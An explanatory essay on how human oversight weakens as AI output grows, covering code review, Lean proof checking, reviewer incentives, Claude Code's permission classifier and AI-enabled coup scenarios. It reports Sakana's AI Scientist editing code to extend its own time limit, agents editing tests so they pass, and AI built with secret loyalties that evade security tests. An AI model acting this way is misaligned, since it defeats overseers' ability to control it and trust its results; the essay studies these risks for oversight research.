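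The most detailed record of this change comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers. Monthly output per developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

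The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts the human figures into approximate counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
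| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes, but nine times as many as before went without any human review. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so the amount of careful reading stayed roughly constant while the amount of code grew.

Human checking can shrink before anyone has shown that the AI is reliable. In this case, AI only had to write quickly, and the company had to trust automated review enough to let changes through. The law firm and bank examples suggest a different route, in which people leave because the AI stops making mistakes.

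The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that this measure misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before undoing it, which is less likely if fewer people are looking.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites older data from the analytics firm Faros AI, which cover more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but had only 9% more bugs. Their reviews took 91% longer, and at that stage the extra code was mostly waiting for people to read it. The company that He and colleagues studied later shortened the wait by letting AI review and automatically approve some changes.

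### Open-source projects

Human review changed less in public projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. Review rates probably stayed stable partly because many open-source projects let only a few maintainers merge code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

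The exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 changes merged in some quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but later reviewed less than 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, the rate fell only to about 40%.

Reviewers also commented less on each piece of code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of their early-2024 level for changes without signs of AI use, and to 36% for changes with them. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor came to submit nearly three times as much code. Multiplying these figures gives perhaps 10% to 30% more comments in total than before. Reviewers seem to have kept up their effort but spread it over far more code, as people did at the company with the output target.

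### Is judgement the remaining human advantage?

Anthropic thinks people are still better at judgement, meaning deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. To track this, the company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

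Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so those percentages do not mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic reports in a footnote that when it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong move, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both results apply to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions most of the time only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions had room for improvement. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either percentage alone, because Anthropic tested both models on the same 129 moments.

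Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using data collected between October 2025 and April 2026. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, about what to do, and Claude made roughly 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Human knowledge was still useful during this period. Users who knew little about their subject reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge.

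The 70% figure is weaker evidence of a human advantage because it includes planning that people would have to do even if the agent had perfect judgement, such as telling it what a program is for. That part of planning passes the "tomorrow" test, but a researcher's choice of the next experiment fails it if the researcher chooses only because the model would choose worse.

Anthropic doubts that people will keep their advantage in research taste. AI may fail at it for a while and then learn it, as it learned to explain jokes. The company also argues that taste matters less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In April 2026 it gave Claude agents an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak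 supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Plans to hand AI research to AI

Anthropic thinks AI will probably come to do most of the work of AI development, while people set the direction and judge the results. In a more extreme scenario, models design their own successors and people mainly oversee and verify. The company says it does not know how well alignment would hold up then, because small flaws in today's models could compound as each model builds the next.

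Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, set out the practical steps in a July 2026 document that Bodkin and colleagues describe. He put Anthropic on the third step and "pushing toward 4". On the third step, people manage the development process only by exception. On the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them, and people still watch only for exceptions, so the plan makes oversight need-based at both steps.

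By August, Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work. Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all this without understanding the work. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore" and thought researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models drive. The start-up Recursive openly aims for AI that improves itself. It relies on automated review to catch models that cheat, but accepts that making such a system safe is an unsolved problem.

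### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians had less time to adjust. In May 2026 OpenAI published a proof on the Erdős unit distance problem, which asks how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. In September one of its models helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe flowing fluids. In October the company released proofs in two settings of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the space needed to turn a needle in every direction. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

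Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the share of new math preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on authors' honesty, so part of the increase could be greater openness. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure.

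Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for any referee to check. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). A referee who checked ten pages every working day would need about a hundred years. Alpöge's announcement was four pages long, but he published 17 million lines of code with it, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). He had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

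### Why Lean works however able the author is

A mathematician who uses Lean first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, which leaves no room for ambiguity. The mathematician or an AI then supplies a proof, which Lean breaks down into elementary steps. A fairly small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, definitions or earlier steps under fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

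The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether a student, a Fields medallist or Claude wrote it. A human referee may skim a routine passage because the author is famous, or overlook a gap because the writing is fluent. The kernel also needs no mathematical insight, because checking a proof in this form is much easier than finding one, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku that took an expert an hour to solve.

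Most barriers against a harmful AI could weaken as the AI gets better at evading them. Lean is unusual because even a more able author can't turn an invalid step into a valid one. But Lean's kernel is software and could contain a bug, which a very capable AI might be better than people at finding. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by running the proof through separately written checkers. They can also have Lean list every axiom a proof relies on, which exposes any step the author assumed instead of proving.

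### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Lean's conventions make some mistakes easy. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem that uses subtraction carelessly may be true in Lean and false in ordinary arithmetic. Another problem is that a statement with contradictory conditions is trivial to prove. For instance, it is provable that every even prime number greater than two is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist.

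For the Riemann hypothesis, this human check is manageable. The statement takes a few lines of Lean, plus the definitions it uses, and thousands of mathematicians know what it should say. They can read those lines and let the kernel check the other 17 million. The human check is harder when an AI develops a new theory, because the definitions are also new and nobody has a familiar version to compare them with. People must then judge whether the definitions capture the intended ideas, which Lean cannot check.

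Lean also can't show that anybody understands the result. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solved problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified and taught to one another until they reached textbooks. AI companies were rushing to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. The medallists feared that mass-producing true-or-false answers would stop mathematicians from developing and passing on ideas in this way. More than 7,000 people signed their statement within a week.

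Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied that the objections "will not age well". In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, proved by humans, already fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He did not consider it a defect that a community of mathematicians may need to interpret an AI's proof.

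His precedent is a good one, but the specialists who built that classification understood their own parts of it. A machine-written proof can be complete before anyone understands any of it. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula holds can still rely on the kernel, but a mathematician who hopes to use the method elsewhere would have to study the proof.

### Referees and authors

Lean has not relieved journals of the work of checking proofs, because mathematicians still write most papers in ordinary prose. Proofs and Prompts, the site that published Kretschmer's essay, introduced a series on the subject by noting that AI makes papers easy to produce while they "remain costly to referee". *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, quoted Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science. He says he sees many more papers from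 people outside mathematics who used a language model to settle a small problem, often without understanding the content, and he finds many of these papers very hard to read. His account fits the pattern in code review, though it does not measure referees' workloads.

Authorship rules keep a role for people however capable AI becomes. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, also reserves authorship for humans. These rules matter even when Lean has checked a proof, because someone must still take responsibility for the choice of statement and for crediting earlier work.

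AI companies have not followed this principle consistently. OpenAI named only itself as the author of the Erdős paper. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this by saying that the whole company had contributed. Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Publishers' rules do not bind these companies because they can publish online without a journal. Some mathematicians also reject the principle. *Quick clarification on authorship* mentions several who refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship.

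### Which checks lasted?

Software and mathematics partly support the idea that checks on the product last longer than checks that depend on people being needed for the work. Wherever AI took over writing code or finding proofs, the understanding that people gained from doing so disappeared. Checks on the product kept up better. The proof checker Lean checked a proof of 17 million lines, and automated code review expanded as output grew.

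Code review and refereeing both check the work itself, and both came under strain. Such checks can fail when each piece of work takes a fixed amount of human time to review, because AI can produce many more pieces. At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of code changes now get no human review. In open-source projects, most contributors' code still nominally got human review, but reviewers left fewer comments per line.

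Automated checks can keep pace with AI, but some are less independent of it than others. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, it may miss the same errors it missed while writing. Ordinary software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, and an agent that can edit the tests may make them pass without fixing the program. Lean avoids both problems because the AI cannot change the rules. Most software has no equivalent because nobody has specified precisely what the whole program should do.

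The checks that lasted therefore need little human time per unit of output and apply a standard the AI cannot alter. The evidence for this is limited. The detailed software data come from one enthusiastic company, the mathematical results span less than a year, and AI became faster and more able at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

Such checks do not show whether anyone understands the work, and people in both fields have proposed testing understanding directly. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want mathematics departments to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations in hiring and training, because a paper no longer proves its author's ability. Students at the California Institute of Technology changed a planned contest for similar reasons. They had invited teams to solve open problems with AI in 40 hours, but after thousands of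 people signed a protest letter, they asked for new proofs of old results instead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, reported that some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their work with mentors.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI companies, in which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to answer at short notice and without AI help. If nobody could explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it. If the people responsible for a quarter of all projects didn't understand them, auditing 17 projects at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such case. The number of audits needed would not grow with the amount of code the company produces, so audits would not become a bottleneck as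 code review did. They estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, but no leading AI company has yet run one.

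## Why do people check less as AI errors become rare?

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code because AI wrote so much of it. People can also check less carefully when the amount of work stays the same and a rule still requires them to review every output. The rule can seldom control how closely they look, which depends partly on how often they expect to find an error.

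### What a careful reviewer costs

Suppose that checking one AI output costs a reviewer $2 in time and effort, that a check always finds an error if there is one, and that her employer pays her only for the errors she catches. Checking is worth her while if

error rate × reward ≥ cost of checking

When 10% of outputs are wrong, the reward for finding an error has to be at least $2 ÷ 0.1, or $20. When 0.1% are wrong, it has to be at least $2,000. Each check is no harder than before, but she now has to do a thousand, on average, to find one error.

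The employer's total bill doesn't have to rise, because it pays the $2,000 only once per thousand outputs, which is still $2 per output. But this works only if the employer can tell when a reviewer has caught a real error, and the reviewer can accept very irregular pay. Employers often see only whether the finished work was right, so they can't tell a reviewer who checked it from one who passed on a correct AI answer without checking it.

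Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School analysed this problem in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025). *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) treats their result as a special case of a broader theorem. Suppose the employer pays a reviewer a fixed reward for every correct output. A reviewer who checks always earns the reward, but one who doesn't check still earns it whenever the AI is right. Checking therefore raises her expected pay by only the error rate times the reward. To justify $2 worth of effort, the reward must be $20 at a 10% error rate and $2,000 at 0.1%, as before, but the employer now pays it on every output.

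In general, if the AI errs with probability p, the expected payment must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. Yin and colleagues proved that as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as p approaches zero. This holds even with spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy or comparisons between reviewers, but under these schemes the cost may grow much more slowly than C/p. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum they proved rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so it triples when the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, while C/p rises a hundredfold.

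Both theorems assume that pay cannot fall below zero, which leaves out the threat of dismissal. If a reviewer would lose a job worth $50,000 to her for missing one error, she should keep doing $2 checks until fewer than one output in 25,000 is wrong. That threat may explain why many people check carefully without a bonus. The threat works only if missed errors are discovered and the employer can trace them to the reviewer.

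### Why a firm might prefer a worse AI

Suppose each error that gets through costs a firm $5,000, and the firm pays reviewers for correct outputs. All figures are per output.

| AI error rate | Expected damage if nobody checks | Pay needed to keep a reviewer checking | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $20 | Reviewer, $20 |
| 1% | $50 | $200 | AI alone, $50 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $2,000 | AI alone, $5 |

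The firm does better with an AI that has a 10% error rate, which costs it $20 per output, than with one that has a 1% error rate, which costs it $50. It does best with a 0.1% error rate, but nobody checks the outputs, even though $2 of checking would prevent $5 of damage.

The example matches the three responses listed in Knowledge at Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research: a firm may delay adopting better AI, run the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had reached a similar conclusion. In its model, a firm that wants effort from its staff is more likely to leave the decision to them and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

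Reviewers need less incentive to check for rare errors when those errors are predictable. Suppose the 0.1% of outputs that are wrong all fall within a recognisable 1%, such as contracts under foreign law. One in ten of those contracts is wrong, so the reviewer needs only a $20 reward to check them and can ignore the other outputs. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others over AI that fails rarely but could fail on any task.

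AI can also make careful work relatively more expensive without changing the error rate. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI saves more effort on passable work than on careful work. The reward that makes care worthwhile is then

(cost of careful work − cost of passable work) ÷ chance that passable work fails

With invented figures of $10, $6 and 20%, the reward is $20. If AI cuts the two costs to $9 and $3, both kinds of work become easier, but the reward rises to $30 because the gap between the costs has grown. Fahn and colleagues show that firms may respond by redesigning the job around passable work at lower pay. A firm can do this by keeping the reviewer's post but no longer paying for the judgement it used to involve.

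Reviewers can check less without being lazy or mistaken. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models fully rational workers who delegate more than is best for their institution, because the effort of checking falls on them while most of the harm from failure falls on the institution. The change can also be abrupt. In the paper's basic model, a worker's gain or loss from delegating is proportional to how much she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, and a small improvement in the AI can move her from nothing to everything. A manager who expects oversight to decline gradually might therefore get no warning.

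Less checking isn't always harmful, however. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time among projects. If the workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result, because they spend less time on each project and complete more of them. The result can get worse only if they overrate the AI and put in too little effort. The model counts the total value of completed projects, so it is of little use for judging the risk of a rare but catastrophic error.

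### Recruiters with good and bad AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran an early experiment on whether people behave this way. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested everyone's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, one that was always right, or no AI. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

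Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application, opened more of its sections and followed the AI's advice less often than those with the 85% AI. They also made slightly better decisions. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of this difference.

The difference in accuracy is weak evidence. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the results that recruiters were right 75.4% of the time with the worse AI, 74.4% with the better one and 72.3% with none. The gap between the two AIs was statistically significant only on a second measure that included recruiters' confidence, and barely so. The instructions also described the better AI more favorably, and this wording may have affected recruiters more than the AI's accuracy did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

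He also noticed that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. The recruiters using it overruled it often enough to lose more than ten points, so in his view they deferred to it too little. The experiment is decent evidence that people look less closely when they believe an AI is reliable, but not that looking more closely would have helped here.

People don't always defer to a good AI. In a study of several hundred radiologists, Alex Moehring and collaborators found that access to an AI tool made no difference to average performance, although the tool alone outperformed about three quarters of them. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* explains that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent opinions, even though both were often based on the same information.

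People seem to defer to automation more often when checking is a chore and accepting is the default. The World Economic Forum cites classic flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation also missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had information in front of them that would have exposed the problem. Psychologists call the failure to keep monitoring a system "automation complacency", and it often accompanies automation bias. A more recent experiment, *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), found that people without suitable incentives accepted AI recommendations even where their own judgement would have done better. Results improved with bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement was likely to add the most, but the bonuses also made the work more tiring, and participants completed fewer tasks.

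### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents provide the best field data, because the software records every approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. This required oversight was very strict, since the agent could not proceed without an answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledged that these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

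Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

Anthropic then tested whether people would refuse dangerous requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check, a classifier that looks for destructive or irreversible actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved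 and missed six that testers had refused.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue lowered the catch rate, but it can't be the main explanation, because testers missed most of the commands even when they were fresh. Most testers had probably never read the requests closely.

On 14 August Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers. A person now decides only if Claude asks them to or makes no progress, defined as three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. People were already checking less while the human step was required, and Anthropic dropped the requirement after measuring how little the step achieved.

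The study is limited because its testers weren't working on their own code and so had nothing to lose from a disaster. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because fewer interruptions make its agents more useful. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the findings, Willison (2026) accepted that constantly asking users for confirmation doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted independent verification of Anthropic's wider security claims. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. That may be good advice if such reviews are rare and users take them seriously, but the experiment gives no evidence that users would.

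### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-paid, fully alert person can miss an error she no longer knows how to recognise. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how this happens to operators of industrial plants and aircraft.

Designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. Operators must do the rest, watch the machine, and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to watching. Research on vigilance had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

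Taking over is even harder. Manual skill declines without use, so an operator who was once expert may be out of practice when she has to step in. She also lacks a current sense of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. And because something has already gone wrong, the operator probably has to take unusual actions that require more skill than normal running did. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

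Much the same can happen with novel tasks. Suppose a lawyer used to draft 200 contracts a year, ten of them unusual. If AI drafts the other 190, she keeps the ten that most need her judgement but loses the routine work that developed it. She may manage well for years on what she already knows. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of people who monitor an automated system rely on skills from doing the job by hand, and that later generations will not have those skills.

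The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors became used to having it.

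| Colonoscopies | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres had AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and it covered only three months on either side of the change. It included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, so the doctors may also have been busier and more rushed. Detection was lower than before even on days with AI, as one would expect if the workload or the patients had changed, though lost skill could produce the same pattern. Three months is also a short time for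 doctors who have done thousands of procedures to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less actively when it was off. That would be a problem of attention, which is probably easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

The study measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they caught its mistakes. The two are related, since a doctor who misses an adenoma when working alone will also miss it when the software does. But reviewing work does not always take as much skill as doing it. A proof, for example, can be easier to check than to find.

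### Justified trust or empty review?

A high approval rate can mean that the AI is good and the reviewer knows it, or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Suppose 30 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. One reviewer rejects 30 outputs, 24 of which are wrong. Another rejects 30 at random to look diligent, and on average about one of those is wrong. Both reviewers approve 97% of the outputs, but the first catches 80% of the errors and the second catches about 3%.

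An organisation needs to know how often reviewers approve wrong outputs compared with right ones. It could have a second person independently redo a random sample of approved work, or ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's. It could also look at timing, since a careful reviewer should take longer over difficult or dangerous items. Spending only a few seconds on every item is a bad sign, and so is catching a smaller share of errors as the day goes on. Reviewers can't easily supply this evidence themselves. Qi and Wang cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't explore enough to find out.

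The Claude Code data suggest that users were doing some of both. They approved 97% of individual commands but rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they could be critical when the question was about what they wanted and the answer was easy to read. Anthropic's earlier report on agent autonomy, which jc-aiwiki summarises, found that experienced users let Claude run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. These users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of that report, includes Anthropic's caveat that some of them may have been changing a default they disliked.

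Neither figure shows whether they interrupted at the right moments, which can be hard for a user to judge. *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's study for the research institute Data & Society, argues that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent and failures are less visible. The study is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, but it also cites the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's agent for automating research. When the agent's experiments ran over a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the finished result might have had no reason to object.

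Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can and can't do, can see what it is doing, has real control over it, and can act in time. A reviewer who lacks these may approve nearly everything because she has no basis for refusing, not because she trusts the agent or is lazy. A bonus or a warning about complacency would not change this. If something goes wrong, she may still take the blame. Passi and Singh call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

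The rarer the errors, the longer an organisation takes to find out which kind of reviewer it has. At an error rate of 0.1%, it must process about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of encountering at least one error, and about 30,000 to expect the 30 errors needed for a rough estimate of the share its reviewers catch. It can find out sooner by planting errors, as the vendor in Anthropic's study did.

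## Which checks on powerful people and institutions depend on human labour?

The people who do an organisation's work can restrain its leaders as well as catch its mistakes. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within hours, lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it found that they had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders only passively. The assembly had the constitutional power to end martial law, but it could use that power only because many of the people sent to stop it made little effort to do so.

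### Refusing, leaking, striking and leaving

Rulers and companies need soldiers, officials, engineers and taxpayers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. Laws protect some strikers and whistleblowers, but these people's leverage comes mostly from being hard to replace. That leverage is therefore as fragile as need-based oversight, and could disappear even if the laws stayed the same.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. The Pentagon found other contractors, so the refusal mainly changed who did the work. Edward Snowden had a larger effect in 2013, when he leaked details of mass surveillance that he had seen as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency. Two months later the agency's director said it would cut about 90% of its system administrators and automate their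 work, so that fewer people would have access to secrets.

Suppose each person that an illegal plan requires has a 2% chance of exposing it, independently of the others.

| People the plan needs | Chance that nobody exposes it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

A large staff is a strong check even if nearly everyone in it is obedient, because a plan that needs 300 people is much riskier for the plotters than one that needs five. This is true even though people don't act independently, since leaders pick loyal subordinates and a soldier is more likely to refuse if he expects others to.

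This restraint can also do harm. Soldiers have overthrown many elected governments, and officials can obstruct a policy that voters chose. Like the practical barriers that Surden described, this restraint blocks good uses of power as well as bad ones.

### Losing leverage gradually

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose this leverage without anyone planning it, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this process with older scenarios in which AI systems rapidly seize control.

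Institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. People also influence institutions without trying to, because institutions need their work. A company has to offer wages that attract staff, and a government that relies on taxes on wages does better when its people are healthy, educated and employed.

AI then becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. An organisation that keeps people where its rivals use AI falls behind, so even managers who would prefer to keep them have a reason to replace them. This can happen without the AI systems conspiring or seeking power.

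As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them. In the economy, people who earn less have less influence over what companies produce. A state that collects its revenue from automated businesses and keeps order with automated police loses less by neglecting its citizens. In culture, a harmful ideology that left its followers unable to work used to put them at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage disappears if AI does the work.

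People who lose ground in the economy, politics or culture have usually been able to recover it through one of the other two. Underpaid workers can vote for a higher minimum wage, and neglected voters can organise a strike. Kulveit and colleagues expected the losses to reinforce each other instead, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn affect the economy. They thought the result could be effectively permanent.

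This is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured every step of it. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticises such scenarios for assuming technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who are losing their jobs might well slow AI down through strikes, elections or unrest while they still have the leverage.

### Seizing power with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described a faster and deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview about the paper, starts with how people stage coups without AI, because the argument depends on what a coup has required until now. A general can't seize a capital alone. Enough soldiers have to join in or stand aside, and afterwards officials have to keep following orders. The paper gives three ways in which advanced AI could remove the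 need for their cooperation:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty that passes security tests and takes effect only after a government or army has deployed the system.
- A few people could keep for themselves an AI that is better than humans at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and so do what used to take a large organisation.

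AI currently can't do most of the jobs that these checks depend on, and established democracies rely on that weakness without having decided to. Few of them have had to ask who an automated army would obey, and the rules on autonomous weapons deal mainly with mistakes and accountability.

AI systems might refuse illegal orders too, but if one model does the work of many people, its copies will tend to refuse together or obey together. If a plan needs 100 people and each has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, the plan survives 13% of the time. If copies of one model replace 95 of those people, and the model has a 50% chance of refusing, the plan survives 45% of the time. The model would have to refuse about 85% of the time to be as good a check as the 95 people it replaced. A leader who controls the model's training could also keep adjusting it until it complied, which is much harder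 to do with an army.

The company that supplies the model could refuse instead, as Anthropic did when it kept two limits on military use. The technology analyst Evans (2026) thought the Pentagon might have a point in that dispute. He wrote that no government can give a supplier a veto over policy, and that no responsible military would send soldiers into the field with a system its supplier might switch off. If so, armed forces will want models that no outsider can withdraw. Such models would be more dependable in an ordinary war, but they would also remove one possible obstacle to a coup. A supplier's veto would in any case leave a few executives to make a decision that was once spread across thousands of people.

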